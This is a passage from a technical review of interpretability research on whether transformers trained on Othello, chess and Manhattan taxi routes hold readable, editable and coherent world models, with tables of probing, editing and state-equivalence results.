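The lower win rates alone are weak evidence, because many kinds of damage would make a network play worse. Karvonen did check, however, that more than 98% of moves remained legal. The gains after random openings are harder to explain as damage. Karvonen suggests that a network reading 20 random moves predicts the kind of game weak players would play. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation.

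The skill edit shows that researchers can control a variable that a chess simulator would not contain. But it is harder to check than a board edit, because the rules of chess determine exactly which moves become legal when a pawn disappears, but not how many more games a network should win when its estimate of the players' skill rises.

### Why edits often need several layers

Li and colleagues edited five layers, and Nanda and colleagues edited all eight, because later layers often reverse a change made at only one. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the probe at the sixth layer read the original colour again. The later layers stopped reversing the flip only when Li and colleagues repeated the edit.

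The original colour can return because attention still reads the vectors of earlier moves, which the researchers did not edit. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare the residual stream to scratch paper. Several layers write parts of the board on it, while others already use those parts to fill in more details or predict the move. Reading the board from a single layer can therefore work well even when controlling it requires edits at several layers.

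Nanda and colleagues also suggest that the network may repair its computations after a disturbance, as researchers have observed in language models. A second copy of the board could have the same effect, but *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports no sign of a second linear copy at layer 5. After the probe's directions were removed from that layer, a newly trained probe was 33% accurate, down from 99.4% and no better than guessing among three labels.

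A single edit can still work if researchers choose the right layer. Hazineh and colleagues found that single-layer edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though probes on those two layers were 99.5% accurate. Karvonen found a similar pattern in the smaller chess network. After deleting a piece at one middle layer, 85.5% of the network's moves were legal on the altered board. The figure was 42.5% at the last layer, about the same as without an edit, and 7.7% at the first.

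Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, offer an explanation for Othello. They blocked the network's attention to earlier moves, starting at a chosen layer. Blocking it in only the last two of the eight layers barely changed the network's loss, but blocking it from the fifth layer or earlier clearly harmed performance. The network seems to have assembled the board by about the fifth layer and to compute the legal moves from it afterwards. If the board is edited before that point, later layers are still working it out from the real moves, and if it is edited after, the change comes too late because the network has already begun to turn the board into predictions.

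### Readable boards that resist editing

Brodjian and colleagues also tested whether an accurate probe is enough to predict a successful edit. They trained the same kind of network on standard Othello and on three simpler games. In two of the simpler games, a player may place a disc on any empty square next to one of their own, and in two of the three, discs never flip.

Their score uses only the moves whose legality changes, which are C3, B4, D6 and F4 in the worked example. Let $d_{\text{real}}$ be the distance between the network's probabilities for these moves and the correct ones for the real board, and $d_{\text{edited}}$ the distance to the correct ones for the edited board. Then

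$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{real}} - d_{\text{edited}}}{d_{\text{real}} + d_{\text{edited}}}.$$

The index is $-1$ if the output still matches the real board and $+1$ if it matches the edited one. Brodjian and colleagues tried edits with linear probes, gradient edits with nonlinear probes, and what they call an inverse map, a small network trained to produce an activation vector from a board. The network's output replaces the original vector at one layer. Probe skill in the table runs from 0, for always guessing each square's most common label, to 1, for a perfect reading.

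| Game | Linear probe skill | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Editing works least well in the game whose board is easiest to decode. The discs in every match of that game follow the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour. The network doesn't need to store colour separately from occupancy, and an edit that puts a white disc on a square where only black discs appear creates a position that never occurs in its training data.

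The game with adjacent placement and no flips is more puzzling, because its legal moves do depend on colour. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map only to positions at the move number where they made the edit, its index rose to +0.86. So the network could respond correctly to an edited board, but the probes did not provide the right edit. A failed edit can mean either that the network does not use the board or that the method does not match how the network stores it. Probe accuracy is not a reliable guide to whether an edit will work, so an overseer has to test edits against known answers.

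### Larger edits, tuning and unreachable boards

The early Othello experiments changed one square at a time, and in Li and colleagues' tests each change affected the legality of only about two moves on average. Larger edits are harder because the probe directions for different squares overlap. Adding $\alpha p_{A1}$, a multiple of the probe direction for A1, to the network's activations changes the probe's score for B2 by $\alpha\,p_{A1}\cdot p_{B2}$, which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. Baldwin found a case in which flipping A1 also flipped B2 and wrongly lowered the probability of a legal move.

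Later work has dealt with this problem when only a few squares change. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) changed several squares at once by adding one vector for each, and reported close to zero errors on 1,000 positions. It counted every move with a probability above 1% as a prediction, so predicting too many or too few moves was also an error. Replacing a whole board is less reliable. In about 28,000 trials, Baldwin overwrote the activations with a vector computed from a position in another game, which worked best after layers 4 and 5. In Baldwin's example, the network clearly separated legal from illegal moves, but its probabilities were not quite right.

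Researchers also tune the strength of their edits, often with the correct answers available. Karvonen tried several combinations of layers and strengths and reported the best results. Choosing the strength separately for each move raised the share of legal moves to about 98%, while a formula that set it automatically did slightly worse than one fixed value. Lee and colleagues tried every combination of ten strengths per square for each test position. This shows that suitable strengths exist, but not that an overseer could find them without already knowing the legal moves. *MetaOthello* (2026), which found that edits carry over between variants of the game, used one fixed strength and describes it as not fully optimised. Brodjian and colleagues come closest to solving the problem, because they chose their settings on one set of edits and tested them on another. Their conclusions stayed the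 same.

Boards that no game can reach have been less of a problem. The edited board in the worked example is unreachable, because it has three black discs and two white, while Black's first move always leaves four black and one white. Brodjian and colleagues searched exhaustively for games leading to their edited boards. In standard Othello, linear edits scored +0.79 on reachable boards and +0.84 on unreachable ones. However, the edited boards were only one disc away from a real position, so the result may not extend to boards unlike anything in the training games.

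### After the next move

These Othello and chess experiments all scored board edits by the network's next move. In a simulator, an edited board stays edited, and a user can keep playing from it. But a transformer returns to the original list of moves at the next step, and that list doesn't include the edit. If White answers the edited position with B4, the list becomes "C4, B4", which is not a legal game.

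Brodjian and colleagues measured how quickly an edit fades in Rayworld, a simulated space where two discs move at constant velocity and the network receives each view as a row of pixels. When they moved one disc with the inverse map, the Edit Index was +0.61 on the next frame but −0.63 one frame later. They made the edit last by calculating where the disc would have been in earlier frames and having the network generate a new history to match. In their examples, the change then lasted through the 15 further frames the network generated.

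This works in Rayworld because the motion is easy to run backwards. Brodjian and colleagues have not shown the same for Othello. Some edited Othello boards, including the one in the worked example, cannot be reached by any sequence of legal moves, so no history could be written to match them. Researchers could instead repeat the edit after every move, but they would need a separate record of the edited board and a rule for updating it, which is what a simulator provides.

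## Is there a readable set of rules behind the decoded board?

To learn what the board looks like after one more move, a user can add the move to Othello-GPT's list and probe the network again. The network then computes which discs flip, usually correctly. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) paired each of 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc with another legal move from the same position that does not flip that disc. The probe's reading of the disc differed between the two moves by about 14 logits (raw scores before softmax). A difference that large can take a reading from near certainty that a disc is "mine" to near certainty that it is "yours".

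The network computes transitions, at least in real games. The second of the five tests, rules, is whether people can also decode how it computes them. If Othello-GPT's weights contained a rule as short as the Python simulator's flip function, researchers could in principle find it and check it once, instead of trusting the network on every untried move.

### Signs of a broken rule

A modest test is whether probes can detect an illegal move from the network's activations. Cao and colleagues considered three rules: the square must be empty, the move must flip something, and the right player must be moving. They took random games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the network's vector for that move. The probes distinguished legal from illegal moves 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they also had to identify the broken rule, they were right 78%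 of the time, against 25% for guessing. At the same layer, a probe for the contents of individual squares was right 99.4% of the time.

Such probes detect violations without giving the rule, since an overseer can't work out from the label "illegal" which discs a legal move would flip. Even for legality, it would probably be more accurate to decode the board and check the move against the official rules, because only the squares in line with the move would have to be right. But that check would use the published rules rather than rules extracted from the network.

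The network doesn't follow the official rule exactly. When Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 complete games by sampling from the network's predictions, 11.5% contained an illegal move. That is an error rate of roughly 0.2% per move.

### A neuron with a rule about A4

Researchers have mostly looked for the rule in the feed-forward networks. Each of Othello-GPT's eight layers has one, with 2,048 units called neurons. In outline, it adds the following to the residual-stream vector $x$:

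$$\sum_{i=1}^{2048} \sigma(u_i \cdot x)\,v_i.$$

Training sets the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$, and $\sigma$ is a function that stays close to zero when its input is negative. Each neuron is therefore a kind of if-then step. If $x$ points far enough along $u_i$, the neuron adds a multiple of $v_i$. Researchers can compare $u_i$ with the probe directions to see which features of the board make the neuron fire, and compare $v_i$ with them to see what the neuron changes on the decoded board.

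A group of student researchers examined Othello-GPT in this way in 2024. They concluded that the network computes the board using "many independent decision rules that are localized to small parts of the board" (quoted by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, 2025). They called this a "bag of heuristics".

The group's case note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one of these rules. In an early position, the probe could not classify the disc on C4 as "mine" or "yours" after the first layer, but correctly classified it as "yours" after the second. The second layer's feed-forward network produced most of this change, mainly through a handful of neurons. One of them, neuron 421, fires when a player has just moved to A4, on the left edge of the board. It shifts the model's representation of the three squares to the right, B4, C4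 and D4, towards "yours", meaning that they belong to the player who has just moved.

The official rule is stricter, because the flips also depend on who owns the discs in the row. The researchers went through 50 games to see what neuron 421 does when its simple rule is wrong. In 37 of them, B4 and C4 belonged to the player who moved at A4 after the move was made. In six of the other 13, B4 or C4 was empty, and the neuron stayed off. In the remaining seven, one or both squares held the other player's disc. The neuron fired anyway and pushed the reading the wrong way, and later layers corrected it. In one of these games, the probe read B4 and C4 as "yours" after the third layer, its reading was unclear after the fourth, and it was correct only after the fifth.

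A second rule keeps neuron 421 off when B4 is empty. A neuron in the first layer fires if A4 has just been played and B4 has not, and this suppresses neuron 421. Three attention heads, which are separate units within a layer's attention mechanism, supply the information about B4. This second rule is always correct because a square in Othello never becomes empty again once someone has played there.

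The revised rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 shift towards "yours". The rule is easy to read, but it covers very little. Neuron 421 supplied about 37% of the change in the reading of C4, and about 60% of its activation came from the move to A4, so the rule explains between a fifth and a quarter of one correction on one square. The idea that the whole board comes from many such rules was a conjecture, which the note left to later work.

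### Finding such rules automatically

Tracing neurons by hand is slow. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh and colleagues instead trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the board. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, here at most four, such as whether E2 is "mine" or whether the last move flipped D1. Each path that ends in a high activation is a readable rule, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine" (the study numbers squares from zero). This is the official rule for a move to C0 along one diagonal.

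They measured the fit by the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that its tree predicts:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (a - \hat a)^2}{\sum (a - \bar a)^2},$$

where $a$ is the real activation, $\hat a$ the tree's prediction and $\bar a$ the average. In the sixth layer, which the study calls layer 5 because it counts from zero, 913 of the 2,048 neurons had an $R^2$ above 0.7. That is 45%. Readable neurons were most common in the sixth and seventh layers.

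Two kinds of experiment tested whether the trees describe something the network relies on. In the first, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy fell sharply when they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations. The trees evidently keep most of what these neurons contribute, though the other neurons still ran normally.

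For each square, the second experiment used two lines of three squares that can make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. Singh and colleagues found the neurons for one line with the trees, switched those neurons off, and compared positions where only that line made the move legal with positions where only the other did. The results below are for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block.

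| Effect of switching the neurons off | Legal by the neurons' line | Legal by the other line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for the line their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and in 99.8% of cases the network still ranked every legal move above every illegal one. Singh and colleagues infer that they have missed other mechanisms. Some of these may be rules with more than four conditions, which their trees were too shallow to express, and others may involve groups of neurons or attention heads.

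A tree also describes only when a neuron fires, which is the "if" half of the if-then step. Of the four neurons whose trees best matched "the last move flipped G2", two recorded the flip on the decoded board and two did something else related to G2.

### Where do the flips come from?

The readable neurons in the sixth and seventh layers mostly compute the legal moves from a nearly finished representation of the board. The transition rule, which flips the discs, has to operate in earlier layers, where Singh and colleagues found fewer neurons that fit a rule.

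Jim Maar's bachelor's thesis, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), studies these earlier steps and proposes that attention copies the colour of each square from earlier moves. The result is a weighted vote on who owns each disc, in which recent moves and moves that flipped the disc count for more. This vote can correct an earlier mistake. In one game, the network wrongly represented the disc on D3 as white after move 18, but the vote at the next move gave most weight to move 16, which had turned the disc black. A simplified version of the vote, which Maar calls a rough approximation, agreed with the attention mechanism's real output on 82% of occupied squares over 64,000 games.

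After copying the old colours, the network still has to flip the discs captured by the latest move. Maar had noticed neurons that seemed to do this. One fired when a move to H7, G6 or F5 captured discs along the diagonal that ends at C2. So Maar wrote a family of flipping rules, each specifying the disc at the far end of the line, the direction, and the number of discs to flip. A neuron counted as following a rule if it was clearly more active when the rule applied than when it didn't.

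For each move, Maar then kept only the neurons whose rules applied and fixed all the others at their average activations. If those neurons compute the flips, the probe should still detect the same flips. The probe did no better than when Maar fixed every neuron at its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons counted as relevant that most of the network was left unchanged. Maar regards this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules, but warns that the experiment covered one narrow family of rules and may have contained a programming error.

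The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Singh and colleagues replaced the readable neurons and left the rest of the network alone, whereas Maar removed everything except the readable neurons. If the flips come from many small contributions, some readable and some not, the first procedure will do little harm and the second will do a lot. Maar's test is more relevant to replacing a simulator, though, because a set of rules that works only while thousands of unexplained neurons keep running doesn't provide a transition rule that anyone can check.

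### Epicycles, or a parallel computation?

Mitchell takes the bag of heuristics as a reason to doubt that Othello-GPT has the kind of world model people usually mean. Mitchell and several collaborators tried and failed to refute the linear probe result from Nanda and colleagues, and Mitchell accepts that the network's moves depend on the decoded board. But Mitchell also expects a world model to be abstract and easy to use, like an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system. Mitchell thinks Othello-GPT is more like Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' motions fairly well, but by adding circles upon circles. One sign is that the network's rules are specific to the 8×8 board and could not easily be adapted to a 10×10 one, while a programmer could adapt the Python simulator with a few small changes.

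Mitchell suggests that people form abstract models partly because their working memory and processing speed are limited. Othello-GPT has fewer such limits. The official rule for legal moves has 960 cases when written out for every playable square, direction and possible number of flipped discs. The network has 16,384 feed-forward neurons, so it has room for all 960 cases and many approximate rules.

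The main reply to this criticism is that a transformer of this shape may not be able to do much better. A person follows a game by updating the previous board after each move. A transformer with eight layers can't do this for a full game of up to 60 moves, because each update needs a later layer than the one before. If the board after move 19 is finished in the fifth layer, it can feed into the vector for move 20 only in the sixth. The board after move 20 is then finished in the sixth layer at the earliest, the board after move 21 in the seventh, and the board after move 22 in the eighth, which is the last.

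*othello gpt 1* (2025), a project on a smaller, 6×6 version of the game, shows the same problem. Linear probes could read the previous board and the discs captured by the last move almost as well as the current board. A move-by-move rule needs both, because the discs of the player who has just moved stay as they are and the captured ones change owner. But the network can't be applying this rule one move at a time, because that would take 31 layers, and it had eight and needed only about five of them to read the board. It must therefore work on many moves at once, from boards that are still unfinished. In those conditions, making quick local guesses and correcting them in later layers may be close to the best available method, and neuron 421 and Maar's weighted vote appear to do this.

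The second part of the reply is that many local checks can still come from a short rule. A circuit built to test all 960 cases at once would contain 960 small detectors, and someone inspecting them one by one might not notice that they are copies of a single pattern. If Othello-GPT's neurons were such copies, an overseer could check the pattern and then check that each neuron fits it.

This part of the reply is weaker, because nobody has shown that the neurons fit such a pattern, and some of those that researchers have examined do not. Neuron 421's rule ignores who owns the discs it changes, so it is not a case of the official rule. It is false in some positions and harmless only because of what other neurons do afterwards. An overseer could read every rule of this kind and still not know whether their sum is right on a new board. The limits of the architecture explain well why the network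 computes the board as it does, but they don't give the overseer a rule that can be checked. Unless someone extracts such a rule from the network as an explicit program, only the designed simulator provides one.

### Four games in one framework

The results above concern networks that each learned a single game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained networks on pairs of games that use the same board but differ in their rules or in the names of the moves. *MetaOthello* defines a game by its starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for updating the board.

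| Game | Starting discs | Legal moves | Opposing discs caught in a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | centre | must catch opposing discs | all flip |
| NoMidFlip | centre | must catch opposing discs | only the two at the ends flip |
| DelFlank | spread out | next to one of the player's own discs | all disappear |
| Iago | centre | must catch opposing discs | all flip, but the names of the moves are scrambled |

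The networks had eight layers, like Othello-GPT, and each network that learned two games trained on 20 million examples of each. Their predictions were close to the best possible for every game. Chawla and colleagues compared the probe directions for the two games inside each network using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between Classic and NoMidFlip was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Between Classic and DelFlank it was about 0.67, but it rose above 0.90 in most layers after a rotation that aligned the two sets of directions as closely as possible. Random directions reach only 0.68 after the same kind of rotation.

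Iago gave the clearest result. Because its moves have different names, its probe directions had a similarity of only 0.03 to those for Classic, but this rose to 0.98 after rotation. Applying a single fixed rotation to the activations at any of the first seven layers also made the network respond to a Classic game with nearly perfect predictions for the matching Iago game. So the network had learned one board for both games, despite the different move names. This is slight evidence against Mitchell's view, because the representation of the board is abstract in at least one respect, although the experiment does not show the same for the rules.

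The shared board also works for editing. When Chawla and colleagues edited a board in one game using the probe directions from the other, the predicted moves changed almost as accurately as with that game's own probe, even for Classic and DelFlank.

### Which rules will the network apply?

Sharing a board causes trouble when the same moves produce different boards in the two games. Suppose White plays A4, with black discs on B4, C4 and D4 and a white disc on E4. In Classic, all three black discs turn white, but in NoMidFlip, C4 stays black. The move is legal in both games, and many more moves may follow before someone makes one that only one game allows. Until then, the list of moves has two correct boards, one for each game, and they permit different replies.

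The best prediction for such a list weights the replies by how likely each game is, and the network encodes an estimate of these probabilities. In the first four layers, a probe for the probability of each game did no better than one given only the moves. From the fifth layer on, the probe was about 90% accurate.

Chawla and colleagues traced the estimate to three components. The fourth layer's feed-forward network amplifies a faint earlier signal about fivefold, writing mainly on squares where the two games disagree. Head 5, an attention head in the fifth layer, then passes the signal to that layer's feed-forward network. Switching off head 5 lowered the probe's margin in favour of the correct game by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head in that layer.

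They also steered the three components towards one game or the other, using lists of moves that were still legal in both, and looked at the next moves that only one game allowed. Without steering, 48% of the probability on those moves went to the ones allowed in Classic. Steering towards Classic raised that share to 68%, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Steering the second most important head in the same way had no effect.

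In a simpler version of this experiment, adding a "NoMidFlip" direction to the activations at the fifth layer made the network favour NoMidFlip's moves, but hardly changed how accurately a probe could read the NoMidFlip board in later layers. Which game's rules the network follows is therefore separate from its record of the board. An overseer who knew only about Classic would train a probe on Classic games and find it accurate, but the decoded squares would give no sign that the network might be about to follow different rules.

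Ordinary testing could easily miss this too. When Chawla and colleagues switched off the three components, the network still put 96.4% of its probability on valid moves, down from 99.9%. The probability on moves valid only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. The components matter in only a small minority of positions, so averaging over all positions mostly hides their effect.

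The networks trained on Classic and DelFlank behaved differently, because random DelFlank games rarely stay legal in Classic for long. Of 20 million such games, about 19,500 were still legal in Classic after five moves, about 19 after ten, and at most one or so after twelve. A longer list of moves that is legal in both games is therefore almost certainly from a Classic game, and a network trained to predict the next move does best by treating it as one.

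On these lists, the Classic probe was right on about 99% of squares at the fifth layer, and the DelFlank probe on only about 67%. The same DelFlank probe was accurate on ordinary DelFlank games, so the network could represent the DelFlank board but had largely stopped doing so where that board was unlikely to be needed. Steering at the fifth layer no longer had any effect. Steering at the second layer did shift the predictions towards DelFlank's moves and raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%, which suggests that the network settles on Classic very early and computes little of the DelFlank board afterwards.

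Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures of two games, in one size of network, and trained each network once. Less balanced mixtures might produce a different division of labour. But the DelFlank lists are legal games under rules that appeared 20 million times in the network's training, and it still applied the rules of Classic to them. A designed simulator loaded with the DelFlank rules would apply them to these lists as it would to any others.

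## Does the network treat two routes to the same state as the same state?

Players can often reach the same Othello board by different routes. The openings F5, D6, C3, D3, C4 and F5, D6, C4, D3, C3 both leave Black with six discs and White with three, on the same squares, and White has the same six legal replies. A designed simulator stores only the board and the player to move, so it holds the same data after either opening. A transformer receives the list of moves, which differs between the two openings. Its attention can look up any move in that list, and its design doesn't force it to make the same predictions after both openings.

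This question matters for coverage, the third of the five tests. If a network's predictions about a state depend on the route taken to it, an overseer who checks the state by one route could still miss errors that appear on another, and there are usually far more routes to check than states.

### Defining a state by what can follow it

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests for this without looking inside the network. The method applies to any world that works like a deterministic finite automaton, with a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next token. Othello and street maps are both examples. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a much smaller one, an automaton with two states that reads 0s and 1s. A 0 leaves the state as it is and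 a 1 switches it, so the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even. The strings "0" and "11" lead to the same state, so adding the same further input to each will also lead to the same state.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, uses this property to define states. Two sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equivalent if, for every continuation $x$,

$$s_1x \text{ is valid} \iff s_2x \text{ is valid}.$$

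According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of valid sequences exactly when grouping sequences by their valid continuations produces a finite number of groups. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group, so for any two states, at least one continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other. Researchers can therefore test a network by comparing the continuations it allows after different sequences.

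The continuation that separates two states may be long, so checking only the next move can be misleading. In principle, a network that allowed exactly the legal next moves after every valid sequence would reproduce the automaton perfectly. But a model can come very close to this standard without any information about the state. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal unless its column is full. Suppose the board has 1,000 rows, and a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of possible boards with no full column is

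$$\left(\tfrac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%.$$

On all of these boards, every move the model can make is legal, although the model has recorded nothing.

### Compression and distinction

A network gives almost every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed only if each of its tokens had a probability above a threshold $\varepsilon$, which they set at 0.01 for the main results. They then compared the continuations the network allows after two sequences with those that are valid.

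Let $D_W$ be the set of continuations that are valid after the first sequence but not the second, and let $B_W$ be the shortest ones, which stop at the first token that makes the difference. Let $D_m$ and $B_m$ be the corresponding sets for the network. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_W \cap D_m|}{|B_W|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D_W|}{|B_m|}.$$

Vafa and colleagues measured distinction by calculating recall and precision for pairs of sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

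They measured compression with pairs of sequences that lead to the same state. The valid continuations are then identical, so a pair fails if the network's predictions differ on even one. Checking every continuation is impossible, so they sampled 30 from the network after the first sequence and checked that every token also had a probability above 0.01 after the second. The compression score is in effect the share of pairs that pass. Both measures are necessary because the Connect-4 model with equal probabilities would pass every compression test but have zero recall for distinction.

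### Taxi rides in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination, and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi trips, another on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. The first had 89 million parameters and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

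On ordinary tests, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes for new trips were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe on the last layer could usually recover the taxi's location.

| Training routes | Top next turn legal | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
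| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly, but it passed the compression test only about half the time. It passed every time when Vafa and colleagues looked just one turn ahead, and failed only over longer continuations.

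They also drew the map implied by 6,400 trips that this network generated. Their algorithm used a real street wherever a trip allowed it and added a false one only when no real street fitted. The resulting map had streets that left an intersection in impossible directions or crossed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct trips at the same rate as the network's errors, and the map drawn from those trips was much closer to the real one.

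Vafa and colleagues added detours to test whether this affects navigation. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn from which the taxi could still reach its destination. The table shows the share of trips that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
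| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A route planner with a correct map would score 100% at every detour rate, because it could replan from wherever the taxi was. The network trained on random walks came close until detours replaced most of its choices. When the replacement was always the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, it still completed 93% of trips with half the turns replaced and 51% with three-quarters replaced. The networks trained on shortest routes had few training examples of a taxi off course, and even rare detours made many of their trips fail.

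### How strict are the measures?

Some of the low scores may reflect the difference between a legal turn and a likely one. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to most legal turns, so its distinction recall would be low even if it tracked every state. These networks also did badly on the compression test, which is fairer to them because the shortest way to the destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the intersection.

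The threshold also affects the results. In a smaller set of trials, Vafa and colleagues repeated the measurements with other values of $\varepsilon$. These are the scores for the network trained on random walks:

| Threshold $\varepsilon$ | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
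| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

No threshold gives perfect scores on all three measures, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network is incoherent at every threshold. But the network looks much better at 0.0001 than at the 0.01 they chose for their main results.

Compression is also a demanding test because one bad token fails a pair. If continuations average 50 turns, each pair has to pass about 1,500 checks. A network that failed one check in 2,200, independently at random, would score only about 0.50. The test may be stricter than necessary for giving directions, but a safety guarantee needs an error rate at least as low as one in 2,200.

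The measures also require a finite automaton that gives the right answers. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave richer or unknown worlds to later work. For now, an overseer can use their measures only in a domain that already has something close to a designed simulator.

### An accurate map and a lost taxi

Low compression scores do not show what went wrong inside the network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same taxi networks and found that the one trained on random walks has an accurate map after all. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. They then used these directions to read the taxi's location on new trips, and the reading was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

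The network uses this location. In 200 test cases, Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to change the taxi's represented location to another intersection next to its destination. The network then chose the correct turn from the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they added the activation direction for a random intersection.

They also decoded part of the transition rule. For each of the eight compass directions, they trained a linear probe to predict which intersection a turn would lead to, and tested it on intersections left out of training. The probes were right 89.2% of the time. This is better evidence of a readable transition rule than anyone has found in Othello-GPT, but the probes were wrong for about one street in ten, and training them required the real map.

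Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to how the network stores its location. It packs 4,516 intersection directions into a small part of the residual stream, with 90% of their variation in 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. If the signal for the true location weakens, the direction for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection.

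The signal is weakest on long trips that are still far from their destination. States at least 60 turns into a trip, with at least 20 turns still to go, made up 0.1% of states on ordinary trips. They made up 5.4% of states on trips like those behind the reconstructed map, and 57.4% of the failures.

The compression test fails for a similar reason. Beckmann and colleagues decoded the taxi's location at the end of both routes in 146 pairs. The two readings matched and were correct in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The errors came later, as the network extended the trip. In another experiment, they kept the two routes fixed and changed only the destination. Compression fell from 0.983 when the destination was 1 to 4 turns away to 0.167 when it was 61 to 99 away.

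So this network usually treats two routes to the same intersection as the same state, and its low compression score mostly reflects how often its later predictions are wrong. A high score can also be misleading. Early in the training of a similar network, compression reached 0.404 when only 1.8% of trips stayed on real streets, because the network could make the same wrong predictions after both routes.

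The networks trained on shortest routes also look much worse internally. Only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard in the first network and 17.1% in the second. Some of the shortfall comes from the method, since a trained probe read 92.3% of locations correctly in the first network, compared with 53.9% for the averaged directions. But as in Othello, accurate reading did not guarantee successful editing. Edits succeeded 20.5% of the time with the probe's directions and 35.5% with the averaged directions.

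An accurate map is of limited use to an overseer if the network can lose track of its position on it. Beckmann and colleagues tried to prevent this in the network trained on random walks by adding the direction for the correct intersection after every turn. The share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691. But they had to follow the turns on the real map to find the correct intersection, so the repair depended on the kind of simulator the network would have to replace.

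### Changing the training

Another approach is to change the training so that the network keeps better track of the state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that ordinary training gives a transformer little reason to summarise the past, because attention can always look it up. They added a small second network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the present one and the next token:

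$$\hat h_{t+1} = p_\psi(h_t, x_{t+1}).$$

Training penalizes the transformer when this prediction is wrong, which favors vectors that change in a regular way from one token to the next. The second network is a learned transition rule, though not one people can read. The transformer can run without it after training.

Teoh and colleagues proved that if the token and vector predictions are both perfect, each vector contains everything from the past that is relevant to predicting the future. A vector could do this by storing the whole route, so the proof does not guarantee that two routes to the same state produce identical vectors.

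They tested the method on the random walks, with a smaller network than the original and six passes through the data instead of one.

| Training | Valid trips | Compression | Valid with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next vector | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

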